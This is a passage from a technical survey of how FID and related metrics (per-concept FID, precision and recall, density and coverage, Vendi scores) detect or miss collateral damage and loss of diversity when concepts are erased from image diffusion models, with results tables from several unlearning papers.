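Schioppa and colleagues suggest as a guideline that FID differences of up to 0.5 are typically imperceptible and those above 1 are noticeable. They don't describe any experiment with human viewers to support this. The guideline comes from tests with 30,000 images from a model that generates 128 × 128 pixel images and has an FID of 9.21 before editing. By this standard, both of their methods noticeably change the model when they remove cats, since each raises its FID to 11.3.

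The guide to eval-learn instead sets an absolute limit of 50, which even real photographs can exceed. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared 512 real ImageNet images with other real ones and got an FID of 58.6. In the same experiment, images that look like pure noise scored 24.7, which would pass, because Chen had optimised them to match the mean and covariance of the reference features.

An absolute FID limit of 50 would also miss damage that is less artificial. SalUn would pass with a score of 31.1 in *VisualErase*, more than twice the original model's, and so would Leonov and colleagues' worst score-based generator, at 10.36. Under the same limit, one version of SafeDiffusion-R1 would pass at 48.50 and the other would fail at 52.28, although their CLIP scores are almost identical.

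Chen also found that two sets of real CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Undamaged images can therefore use up nearly half of the allowance in a small test and almost none of it in a large one.

Schioppa and colleagues' rule is sounder because it concerns differences, so part of the baseline cancels. But FID is a squared distance, so the same change in the images can raise it more for a model that starts further from the photographs. If an edit moves their model straight away from the photographs and raises the score from 9.21 to 9.71, the distance grows by 0.081. A model that really is twice as far away would start at 36.84, and the same increase in distance would raise its score by 0.99. Under the rule, the first change would be imperceptible and the second would be on the edge of noticeable.

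Published scores for one model can differ far more than this. Mandal and Gottwald report FIDs of around 12 for an ImageNet generator whose developers reported about 2.3, and they attribute the gap to using 22,000 images instead of 50,000. The smaller number of generated images can't explain the whole gap, because even if all of the 2.3 were sampling bias, it would rise only to about 5.2. Other differences must have contributed, such as a smaller reference set or a different guidance strength.

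Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add that FID depends on the exact copy of the Inception network used. They warn that even small differences in protocol can lead researchers to rank models incorrectly when they take scores from other papers.

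## What damage to other concepts can a low score hide?

Removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD raises real-image FID by 0.44, from 13.24 to 13.68. Viewers would not notice a rise that small, according to the guideline from Schioppa and colleagues. But Lyu and colleagues also tested other concepts one at a time and found that the same edit badly damages the model's pictures of Mickey Mouse.

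### Five other concepts after the removal of Snoopy

Lyu and colleagues searched the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder for the concepts closest to Snoopy and chose Mickey, Spongebob and Pikachu. They added "dog", the broader category Snoopy belongs to, and "legislator", which they picked at random.

They put each word into 80 prompt templates, such as "graffiti of the …", and generated ten images per template with the original and the edited model. Original-model FID then compares the two sets of 800 images for each concept. According to the paper's supplement, Lyu and colleagues used the same seed throughout, so an unedited model would score 0. The last column gives real-image FID on 30,000 COCO captions, where the original model scores 13.24:

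| Method used to remove Snoopy | Mickey | Spongebob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 129.07 | 113.90 | 72.18 | 45.94 | 55.18 | 13.68 |
| Concept Ablation | 110.85 | 79.49 | 71.22 | 96.36 | 55.74 | 15.42 |
| Selective Amnesia | 53.64 | 57.65 | 42.95 | 75.72 | 47.42 | 16.84 |
| SPM | 28.39 | 30.75 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 | 13.24 |

ESD has a better COCO score than Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia. On Mickey, however, ESD has the worst score of the four methods, and Selective Amnesia's score is less than half of ESD's.

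The CLIP results in the supplement help to interpret these numbers. After ESD removes Snoopy, the CLIP score for Mickey falls from 71.94 to 54.01 (these scores seem to include the factor of 2.5). The share of Mickey images that fit a substitute better than Mickey, as measured by CLIP, rises from 2.5 to 45 percent. For legislators, the CLIP score barely changes, from 57.64 to 56.44, and the share that fit a substitute better rises only from 8.9 to 11.3 percent. So ESD seems to have damaged the model's ability to draw Mickey, but for legislators it seems mostly to have produced different images that still fit the concept.

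Lyu and colleagues then used ESD to remove Mickey and Spongebob as well. Pikachu's FID rose from 72.18 to 137.23 and its CLIP score fell from 64.92 to 53.53, while the COCO FID improved slightly, from 13.68 to 13.46.

### Why 129.07 and 13.68 are on different scales

The Mickey score is an original-model FID, which starts at 0, while the COCO score is a real-image FID, which starts at 13.24. Only the 0.44 rise in the COCO score reflects the edit, so we can't conclude from the two scores that Mickey came out nine times worse than the COCO pictures.

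Sample size matters even more. Earlier comparisons between sets of real photographs gave a bias of roughly 56,000 to 81,000 divided by the number of images, which would be 70 to 101 points at 800 images. The true bias is probably lower, because the formula becomes unreliable for such small samples and pictures of a single concept vary less than photographs in general. Using the same seed for both sets reduces the bias only if the edit barely changes the pictures. If ESD gives each legislator a new pose and background, much of the 55.18-point score could be sampling error, which would fit the almost unchanged CLIP score.

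Damage to Mickey also affects a much larger share of the Mickey set (all 800 images) than of the COCO set (hardly any). The effect on FID is roughly proportional to the square of the share of images damaged, so the same damage changes the COCO score much less.

This dilution explains why the COCO score misses the damage to Mickey. The score would miss a change that affects every picture, as ESD's redrawing may do, for a different reason. It compares the images with a reference set of photographs, and an edit can change all of the images without moving them further from those photographs.

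### Stronger edits with the same COCO score

SPM has a setting for how strongly it pushes the model away from the target. Lyu and colleagues removed Snoopy at four strengths:

| Measure | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy | 57.49 | 55.48 | 52.86 | 50.59 |
| FID for Mickey | 27.06 | 28.39 | 28.90 | 29.80 |
| FID for Spongebob | 30.44 | 30.75 | 32.41 | 33.75 |
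| FID for Pikachu | 18.90 | 18.61 | 21.40 | 22.29 |
| FID for dogs | 9.76 | 10.11 | 11.65 | 12.57 |
| FID for legislators | 6.50 | 7.40 | 8.66 | 10.08 |
| FID on COCO captions | 13.24 | 13.24 | 13.24 | 13.26 |

FID rises for all five concepts from the weakest setting to the strongest, though Pikachu's dips slightly at first. The score for legislators rises by more than half, while the COCO score changes by 0.02. None of these increases is large compared with ESD's scores, so they are not evidence of serious damage. But they show that the edit can increasingly change other concepts while the COCO score stays almost the same.

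Another test in the supplement gives a more worrying result. SPM limits side effects in two ways. During training, it penalises changes to other concepts, and during generation, it weakens the adapter when a prompt has little to do with the target. Lyu and colleagues removed Mickey with and without these safeguards:

| Version of SPM | Snoopy | Legislator | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 103.50 | 60.61 | 13.66 |
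| Training safeguard only | 50.33 | 27.29 | 13.12 |
| Both safeguards | 31.28 | 10.67 | 13.25 |

The version with only the training safeguard has the best COCO score, better even than the original model's 13.24, but it changes pictures of the legislators more than twice as much as the full method does. The full method's advantage comes partly from a weaker edit. Its pictures for Mickey prompts still resemble Mickey more, with a CLIP score of 63.04 compared with 53.67 for the version with one safeguard.

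### Van Gogh, Vermeer and the integrity metric

Schioppa and colleagues found the same problem with artists' styles. They removed Van Gogh's style from their own text-to-image generator, then prompted it for images in the style of Vermeer. In their example images, EraseDiff and Selective Amnesia also substantially changed the Vermeer-style images, though both edited models' FIDs were within 0.5 of the original model's and their CLIP scores within 0.2.

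To measure such changes, they generate an image with the original model and another with the edited model, using the same prompt and seed, and compute how different the two look. The average over many prompts is the integrity metric:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,g}\left[\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G_O(c, g),\, G_E(c, g)\big)\right]$$

Here $G_O(c, g)$ and $G_E(c, g)$ are the original and edited models' images for prompt $c$ and seed $g$. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing their neural network features at matching positions. It is 0 for identical images, and Schioppa and colleagues scale it to run from 0 to 1. Lower values are better, despite the metric's name.

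These are the results for removing Van Gogh:

| Model | FID | CLIP score | Integrity metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.21 | 29.5 | 0 |
| OVW | 9.0 | 29.6 | 0.08 |
| Saddle | 9.4 | 29.4 | 0.09 |
| Selective Amnesia | 9.7 | 29.3 | 0.20 |
| EraseDiff | 9.0 | 29.6 | 0.21 |
| ESD | 14.2 | 28.1 | 0.33 |

EraseDiff and OVW have identical FIDs and CLIP scores, but EraseDiff's images differ from the original model's far more than OVW's do. Schioppa and colleagues developed OVW and Saddle, which penalise changes to the model's noise predictions for other prompts, so both methods should do well when their images are compared with the original model's. OVW also trains on images of concepts close to the target. For Van Gogh, these images came from prompts about other painters, excluding Vermeer to keep the test fair. Without this extra training, OVW preserved the content of a Vermeer-style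 painting but turned it grey.

The paper reports that the metric's variance over three runs was at most 0.02. That figure is presumably the spread between runs, because a true variance of 0.02 would mean a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the gap between EraseDiff and OVW.

The metric is less prone to dilution than FID. If an edit damages 10 percent of the images so that each differs from the original by 0.5, and leaves the rest unchanged, the metric is 0.05. If the edit damages only 1 percent, the metric is 0.005, a tenfold drop. In the earlier FID example, the same reduction in damaged images lowered the score more than eightyfold. A value of 0.005 would still be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. But the metric is computed from a separate distance for each prompt, so researchers can sort the prompts and look at the worst ones, which FID doesn't allow.

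The integrity metric, however, penalises any visible change, including harmless ones. When Schioppa and colleagues used Saddle to remove cats, grass appeared under the frog in one picture, which raised that picture's LPIPS distance. Like original-model FID, the metric would also penalise a method for repairing a badly drawn hand. Harmless changes may therefore account for a lot of EraseDiff's 0.21. The score is also an average over all the retained prompts, so it doesn't show what happened to Vermeer in particular. The evidence for Vermeer consists of example images, with no count of how often the style failed.

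Lyu and colleagues measured how removing one painter affects others. After ESD removes Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for Caravaggio falls from 74.05 to 65.18 and the score for Andy Warhol falls from 71.56 to 61.63, while the FID on COCO rises only to 13.96.

### Pikachu and the bananas

Other painters and cartoon characters are obvious things to check. Bananas are less obvious. Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu with each of the seven methods in HUB, then asked the edited models for the 100 dictionary words closest to "Pikachu" in CLIP. A vision-language model judged ten images per word. For some of the words, this is how many of the ten were correct:

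| Prompt word | Original model | UCE | Concept Ablation | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lemon | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Easter bunny | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

In the example pictures, ESD and Receler fail to produce a banana, while MACE draws one in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues conclude that the methods removed the colour yellow along with Pikachu. This plausibly explains the banana results, but not the results for Easter bunnies.

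Ten images per word is a small sample, and the researchers picked these words by hand to illustrate the effect. The full test, which uses 100 words for each of ten cartoon and game characters, is much stronger evidence. The original model draws 57.8 percent of the images correctly. This falls to 55.2 percent after Concept Ablation, 50.3 percent after UCE, 37.1 percent after Receler and 32.9 percent after ESD. ESD's real-image FID for the same ten characters averages 13.959, which is 0.76 above the original model's. COCO contains photographs of bananas, but too few for the score to change much when a model can no longer draw them.

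Other studies find the same pattern with different ways of choosing neighbouring concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) collected groups of related concepts using language models and ImageNet's category tree. People then checked the list and removed anything that image generators already struggled to draw. CLIP recognised the styles of similar artists in 69.0 percent of the original model's images. After one artist's style was removed, that fell to 61.0 percent with UCE and 22.8 percent with Receler. Removing a concept also damaged concepts that often appear with it, such as the moon when the sun was removed. Accuracy on these remaining concepts fell from 88.5 percent to 57.5 percent with Receler.

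In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues tested concepts even more similar to the erased one. After ESD removed the Welsh springer spaniel, a classifier recognised the right breed in 20 percent of the images of the five most similar dogs. In a separate test, ESD removed the English springer, and accuracy on unrelated things such as churches and parachutes fell much less, from 86.4 to 68.6 percent.

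The damage can also reach concepts that seem unrelated to the target. *DriftScope* (2026) reports that accuracy on some unrelated classes fell by up to 18.9 percentage points while FID and KID stayed flat. It overstates the problem, though, when it says that the model is "already nearly unusable" by the time these scores worsen. Removing Snoopy with Selective Amnesia raised FID on COCO from 13.24 to 16.84, but the edited model's Mickey pictures had a CLIP score of 72.54, slightly above the original's.

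### Counting, positions and colours

An edit can also damage the model's ability to combine concepts while leaving each concept intact. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this damage in 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts without nudity from two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. One example prompt is "a green banana and a brown dog", which a model can get wrong by leaving out the dog or swapping the colours.

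The table shows six of the methods. FID is on 10,000 COCO images, and higher is better in the other columns:

| Model | FID | Colours | Positions | Counting (T2I-CompBench++) | Counting (GenEval) | Two objects (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.87 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| EAP | 17.46 | 0.325 | 0.070 | 0.428 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.209 | 0.240 |
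| SPM | 18.04 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.309 | 0.323 |
| ACE | 18.34 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 0.259 | 0.199 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.097 | 0.035 |

ESD raises FID by only 0.09, but its GenEval scores drop by 25.6 percent for counting and 31.7 percent for drawing two objects. ACE has a worse FID than ESD but scores better on nearly every measure of composition. EAP has the best FID of all 17 methods, better than the original model's, but its score for positioning objects falls by 40.4 percent.

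AdvUnlearn, which trains the model to resist prompts designed to bring the target back, is the clearest case of damage hidden by a low FID. Its FID is 18.48, almost the same as the 18.49 for a version of another method, ResAlign. But its average score on T2I-CompBench++ falls by 36.6 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for that version of ResAlign. Only SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff have FIDs high enough to be a clear warning. The other 14 methods have FIDs between 17.46 and 19.10.

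Some of these percentages make the damage look larger than it is. The original model is already poor at placing objects, so EAP's 40.4 percent fall is a drop from 0.117 to 0.070. On GenEval's position test, EAP scores slightly above the original model, 0.035 against 0.033. AdvUnlearn's counting score falls by half on one benchmark but by only 7.8 percent on the other. On both, it struggles with prompts that combine several things. It does as well as the original model with a single object, but with several it often leaves out the first one in the prompt.

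FID can miss the problem because it doesn't take the prompt into account, and a picture of a brown dog without a banana can still look like an ordinary photograph. The CLIP score does take the prompt into account. On a separate set of harmless prompts, it fell by 23.4 percent for AdvUnlearn and 10.4 percent for ESD, but by only 5.7 percent for EAP, so it is a weaker warning sign for EAP.

### Computing FID for each concept

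One remedy is to compute a separate FID for each concept that should survive, as Lyu and colleagues did. Damage to Mickey is then no longer diluted, because it affects every image in the test for that concept. This does little to detect errors in counting or colours, which have to be judged against the prompt.

Schioppa and colleagues considered this remedy and rejected it, partly because of the computation it requires. According to Lyu and colleagues, generating an image takes about three seconds on one A100 graphics card. At that rate, covering HUB's 100 neighbouring words with 800 images each would take nearly three days for a single edited model, and 10,000 images each would take about five weeks. HUB's test needs only ten images per word, or 50 minutes in total, because a detector judges each image separately and doesn't have to estimate a covariance matrix. Testing a handful of concepts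 with 800 images each is practical, but the result then depends heavily on which concepts are chosen.

Someone choosing neighbours for Pikachu by hand would probably list other cartoon characters and miss bananas. Moon and colleagues found bananas by taking the dictionary words closest to "Pikachu" in CLIP, but this method covers only words near the target, and unlearning may also damage more distant concepts. *DriftScope* instead ranks words by how much their cross-attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture, differ between the original and edited models. Researchers could then use images to test whether the highest-ranked concepts were damaged.

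The test is also too easy if a method was trained on the concepts used to judge it. Thakral and colleagues find related concepts by comparing the average image features of each class. They use this procedure to choose both the concepts their method should protect and those in the main test. Their method keeps 92.6 percent accuracy on the breeds closest to the Welsh springer spaniel, but this may be weak evidence of how well it preserves concepts it wasn't trained to protect.

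It is sometimes unclear what should survive unlearning. When SPM removes Mickey, it also alters Minnie. Lyu and colleagues count this as a failure, but note no agreed answer on whether removing Mickey should also remove features such as the round black ears. A high FID for Minnie could therefore mean either that the edit damaged a related concept or that it removed Mickey thoroughly.

Schioppa and colleagues also object that the scores for different concepts may be on different scales. After SPM removes Snoopy, the FID is 28.39 for Mickey and 7.40 for legislators, but this doesn't establish that the damage to Mickey was four times as great. FID's sampling bias is larger for concepts whose pictures vary more. Researchers could reduce the problem by dividing each concept's score by the baseline described earlier, the FID between two runs of the original model with different seeds. Lyu and colleagues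 don't report this baseline.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses the same five concepts to test the removal of Snoopy and takes the scores for earlier methods from another paper's protocol. On Mickey, it lists 38.44 for Concept Ablation, compared with 110.85 in the table above, and 33.06 for SPM, compared with 28.39. Concept Ablation's score is nearly four times SPM's in the table above, while in this paper SPM's score is about 14 percent lower than Concept Ablation's.

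Schioppa and colleagues also object that separate scores may not produce an overall ranking. For example, ESD does better than Concept Ablation on dogs but worse on Mickey. This objection seems weak, because the two methods have different side effects, and which of these matter more depends on what people will use the model for. Averaging the scores would only hide these differences.

A more serious limitation is that a high FID for a concept doesn't show what went wrong. ESD's FID for Mickey is 129.07. In the supplement by Lyu and colleagues, Pikachu's FID is almost the same, at 129.52, after Selective Amnesia removes both Snoopy and Mickey. But Pikachu's CLIP score rises from 72.60 to 74.55, and the substitute gets the higher CLIP score for only 3 percent of the images, compared with 45 percent for ESD's Mickey. The ESD model had largely lost Mickey, while the Selective Amnesia model still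 drew a recognisable Pikachu, perhaps with worse image quality.

Accuracy for each concept separates these cases better. George and colleagues report it separately for related and general concepts, alongside FID. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) divides the edited model's accuracy by the original's, so that a concept the original already drew badly doesn't count against the edit. For ESD on HUB's characters, this would give 32.9 / 57.8, or about 0.57, for the neighbouring words. The paper computes the same ratio for unrelated control concepts and subtracts the neighbours' ratio from it. If ESD's control ratio were 0.95, the gap would be 0.38, and most of the damage would be to concepts close to the target. If the control ratio were also 0.57, there would be no gap, and the damage would be much broader.

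## Does FID register a loss of diversity?

An edited model can generate every concept correctly and still lose variety. If every request for a dog now produces the same beagle in the same pose, a classifier still correctly labels every image as a dog.

FID responds to some losses of diversity and barely to others. It pools the images from all prompts, so variety across prompts, such as the difference between pictures of buses and pictures of kitchens, can mask a collapse in the variety that each prompt produces with different seeds.

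### How pooling hides a collapse

The law of total variance splits a feature's variance accordingly. With $X$ for the feature's value and $T$ for the prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid T]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid T)]$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the averages for different prompts. The second is the average variance among images generated from the same prompt.

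Suppose that a feature has a variance of 1 in the reference set, with 0.8 lying between prompts and 0.2 within them. If the edit leaves the mean unchanged, the one-feature formula gives these scores:

| What the edited model loses | Variance left | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variety within prompts | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.011 |
| All variety across prompts | 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.306 |
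| All variety | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Complete collapse within every prompt adds only 0.011, about a twenty-seventh of what the loss of variety across prompts adds.

Even the FID of 0.011 assumes that the collapsed model produces the average image for each prompt. If it instead always produces an ordinary image, such as the one the original model generates with seed 32, FID can miss the collapse entirely. These images vary around their prompts' averages as much as before, so over many prompts the variance is still 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the FID is still 0. A COCO test with one image per caption can't reveal such a collapse, because it generates no second image to compare with the first.

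The 80/20 split is only an assumption. *Scendi Score* (2024) proposes a way to separate the two sources of variety and found that both the prompts and the generator contribute on COCO captions. A CIFAR-10 generator has ten class labels instead of thousands of captions, so more of the variety probably lies within each label, and FID should be more sensitive to its loss.

Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, propose computing FID separately for each class and averaging the results. To show why this is needed, they compare two distributions, each with two classes that form rings around the same centre. The radii are 1 and 3 in the first distribution, and 1.5 and 2.5 in the second. They give the FID between the two as 0, but it is about 0.03, because variances average across classes but standard deviations don't. The example works if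 the last radius is 2.78 instead of 2.5.

Their simulation supports the same point. They repeatedly cut a class's pool of real handwritten digit images by a third, until less than 2 percent was left. When only some classes collapsed, the within-class score reacted more strongly than ordinary FID. They also prove that ordinary FID is never greater than the within-class score plus the FID between the class averages, so ordinary FID can be low even when the within-class score is high.

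This remedy is hard to apply to text prompts, since each one would need thousands of images.

### Equal scores for opposite faults

FID also can't distinguish a loss of quality from a loss of diversity. For example, images might have two uncorrelated features, one for sharpness and one for content. Every image in the reference set has a sharpness of 1, and the content values are uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

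One edited model keeps the full range of content but blurs a quarter of its images, which lowers their sharpness to 0. The mean sharpness falls by 0.25 and its standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.433, so the FID is $0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25$. The other model's images are all sharp but cover only the middle half of the content range. This reduces the standard deviation of content from 1 to 0.5, so the FID is also $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$.

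Real generators can also have similar FIDs despite opposite faults. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two generators of handwritten digits with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but omitted some of the ten, while the other produced poor digits that seemed to cover all ten.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues replace the single score with two measures. Precision is the share of generated images that could have come from the reference distribution. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the generator can produce. In the constructed example, the blurring model has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, while the repetitive model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

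Formally, they write the reference distribution $P$ and the generated distribution $Q$ as mixtures with a common part $\mu$:

$$P = \beta\,\mu + (1 - \beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\,\mu + (1 - \alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

Here $\alpha$ is the precision, $\beta$ is the recall, $\nu_P$ is what the generator misses and $\nu_Q$ is what it wrongly adds. Several choices of $\mu$ are usually possible, and together they give a curve of precision and recall values. The paper estimates this curve by sorting the Inception features of both image sets into 20 clusters and comparing how many images from each set fall into each cluster.

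Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found a case where this estimate fails. When they restricted the face generator StyleGAN to a narrow range of high-quality, very similar faces, the clustering method gave it the lowest precision of the four versions they compared. They suspect that the many similar images formed clusters containing no real photographs.

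Their replacement draws a sphere around each image's feature vector, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. They use $k = 3$ and 50,000 images per set. An image counts as covered if its feature vector lies inside at least one sphere from the other set.

They used this version to examine two other StyleGAN setups with almost equal FIDs. One produced good faces with less variety, while nearly all of the other's faces were of low quality. Precision and recall distinguished between the setups.

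They also found very low recall but quite good FIDs for pictures of lemons and broccoli from BigGAN, another generator. Real pictures of these subjects vary little, so missing much of their variety adds little to the squared distance that FID measures. Computing a separate FID for each concept helps to find damage to Mickey, but it can still fail to detect that pictures of lemons have become repetitive.

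### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, show that unusual images distort both measures. A single odd photograph has a very large sphere, and poor generated images that fall inside it still count towards precision. Scattered, unrealistic generated images also have large spheres, which can cover real photographs and raise recall. They propose density and coverage instead:

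| Measure | Spheres surround | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Reference images | Share of generated images inside at least one sphere |
| Recall | Generated images | Share of reference images inside at least one sphere |
| Density | Reference images | Average number of spheres containing a generated image, divided by $k$ |
| Coverage | Reference images | Share of spheres containing at least one generated image |

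In one of their examples, generated images clustered around an odd photograph have a precision of 100 percent but a density of 60 percent.

Density and coverage also have known values for a perfect generator. The expected density is 1. For large sets of $N$ reference images and $M$ generated ones, the expected coverage is approximately

$$1 - \left(\frac{N}{M + N}\right)^k$$

With $k = 5$, this gives 0.969 for 10,000 images in each set but 0.38 if there are only 1,000 generated images, so a small test would make even a perfect generator appear to lack variety.

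Density can exceed 1, which makes high values hard to interpret. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds density unreliable as the number of samples grows. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which unusual real images inflate density, and proposes versions that limit the influence of such images.

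Coverage has the opposite weakness. One generated image is enough to cover a sphere, so a rare image counts fully even when nearly all of the model's other outputs are repeats.

Like FID, all four measures pool the images from every prompt, so none of them can detect a collapse within prompts if the test generates only one image per caption. Recall can detect it if the test generates several images per caption. If a model generates ten identical images per prompt, the third-nearest neighbour of each image is a copy at distance 0, so the sphere around each image shrinks to a point and covers almost nothing. Coverage is less sensitive, because one good image counts as much as ten copies of it.

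### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure variety without a reference set. The user chooses a function that rates the similarity of two images, with 1 for identical images. The ratings for all pairs of $n$ images form a matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

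The result is an effective number of distinct images. Ten completely different images score 10 and ten identical ones score 1. Nine copies of one image plus one different image score only 1.38, because rare images add little to the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers versions that give rare images more weight.

The score ignores quality, so forty smeared images that look nothing alike could score close to 40. Friedman and Dieng therefore say that it needs to be paired with a separate quality measure. The score also depends on the similarity function. *CuRe* (2025), which tests how well generators depict different cultures, calls the score's dependence on the image encoder a main drawback. If the encoder barely distinguishes between dog breeds, a model that draws only beagles will score almost as high as one that draws many breeds.

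A Vendi score for the whole test set also mixes variety that comes from the prompts with variety that comes from the model. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sets of DALL·E 3 pictures. One set shows many breeds of dogs and birds for similar prompts, while the other shows the same dog and bird in many different scenes. The ordinary score ranks the second set as more diverse, although the prompts specified the different scenes.

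They correct for this with a second similarity matrix, for the prompts, which splits the ordinary score into two factors:

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \text{Conditional-Vendi} \times \text{Information-Vendi}$$

Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that the prompts don't explain, and it is higher for the set with many breeds. It doesn't need repeated prompts, because it can compare images from similar prompts. But if every prompt were completely unlike the others, it would equal 1 whatever the images looked like.

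The simpler approach is to generate images from several seeds per prompt and compute a separate score for each prompt. *LatentCRF* (2024), a paper on faster image generation, uses 16 seeds for each of 1,632 prompts and averages the Vendi scores. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also reports the average similarity between pairs of images for the same prompt. That average is easy to understand but changes little once the images are fairly varied. If the number of equally common, completely different images rises from 50 to 100, the average falls only from 0.02 to 0.01, while the Vendi score doubles.

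### What unlearning papers have measured

Few unlearning papers report any of these measures, which are more common in general image generation. For example, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists precision and recall alongside FID for ImageNet generators. BigGAN-deep has a precision of 0.87 but a recall of only 0.28, while the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.57.

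Heng and Soh did measure precision and recall when they removed airplanes from a CIFAR-10 generator with Selective Amnesia. The penalty in the table is the strength with which their method resists changes to important weights:

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 |
| Trained only on the other nine classes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| Selective Amnesia, penalty 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 |
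| Selective Amnesia, penalty 50 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 |
| Selective Amnesia, penalty 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 |

This explains the surprisingly good FIDs earlier. The edited models gained precision and lost recall, which Heng and Soh interpret as slight overfitting. Each step down the table improves FID and reduces recall. The losses in recall are small, at most 0.030, but a reader who saw only FID would conclude that the edit had only improved the model.

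The loss of diversity was larger on STL-10, another dataset of photographs in ten classes. Recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713, while precision rose from 0.356 to 0.378. FID got worse this time, from 14.5 to 18.0, but a reader who saw only FID might blame image quality. Heng and Soh suspect they replayed too few of the original model's images during training, having used only 5,000.

*Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) compares more methods on the same two datasets. Its own method, SFD, removes a class while training a generator that needs only one step:

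| Model | CIFAR-10: FID | Precision | Recall | STL-10: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7.94 | 0.642 | 0.520 | 26.52 | 0.557 | 0.453 |
| ESD | 12.68 | 0.771 | 0.385 | 39.32 | 0.523 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.25 | 0.781 | 0.318 | 20.78 | 0.571 | 0.542 |
| SFD | 5.35 | 0.659 | 0.547 | 18.82 | 0.554 | 0.405 |
| SFD, trained with guidance | 7.27 | – | – | 15.32 | 0.598 | 0.355 |

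Choosing between models by FID can mean picking the one with less varied images, as measured by recall. On CIFAR-10, SalUn has a better FID than ESD but a lower recall. On STL-10, adding guidance to SFD's training improves FID from 18.82 to 15.32 but lowers recall from 0.405 to 0.355.

The gap between the retrained model and the edited models on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret, because unlearning may not be the only reason for the edited models' low recall. ESD and SalUn ran the network 2,000 times per image and the retrained model 1,000 times, which suggests that only the edited models used guidance. Guidance often increases precision but reduces variety.

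Recall also depends heavily on the protocol. Both papers test a model trained on CIFAR-10 without airplanes, but one reports a recall of 0.783 and the other 0.520.

All of these results come from small generators with class labels. Nobody seems to have measured variety within a text prompt for edited versions of Stable Diffusion, even where researchers have generated suitable images. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, avoid FID partly because of concerns that it doesn't reflect diversity. They generate ten images per prompt but use the CLIP score, which doesn't measure variety either. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, remove individual training images from Stable Diffusion and generate 16 images per prompt at each evaluation. They score these images for quality and for similarity to the forgotten image,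 but not for similarity to one another.

For some edits, there is a realistic risk that the images generated from a single prompt will become too similar. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines why models distilled to need fewer steps tend to produce similar images from different seeds, and suggests that they fix the layout almost entirely in the first step. SFD also relies on distillation. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) addresses a loss of diversity under reinforcement learning, the method Kumar and colleagues used to train SafeDiffusion-R1. A loss of diversity could therefore partly explain that model's higher FID.

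Testing for this would take little compute. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses 40 prompts with 40 images each, and the same seeds for every model. At three seconds per image, that is 80 minutes of generation per model. An average Vendi score of 6 for the edited model and 12 for the original would mean that the edited model had lost half of the effective variety within prompts.

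## Can FID show that the concept was forgotten?

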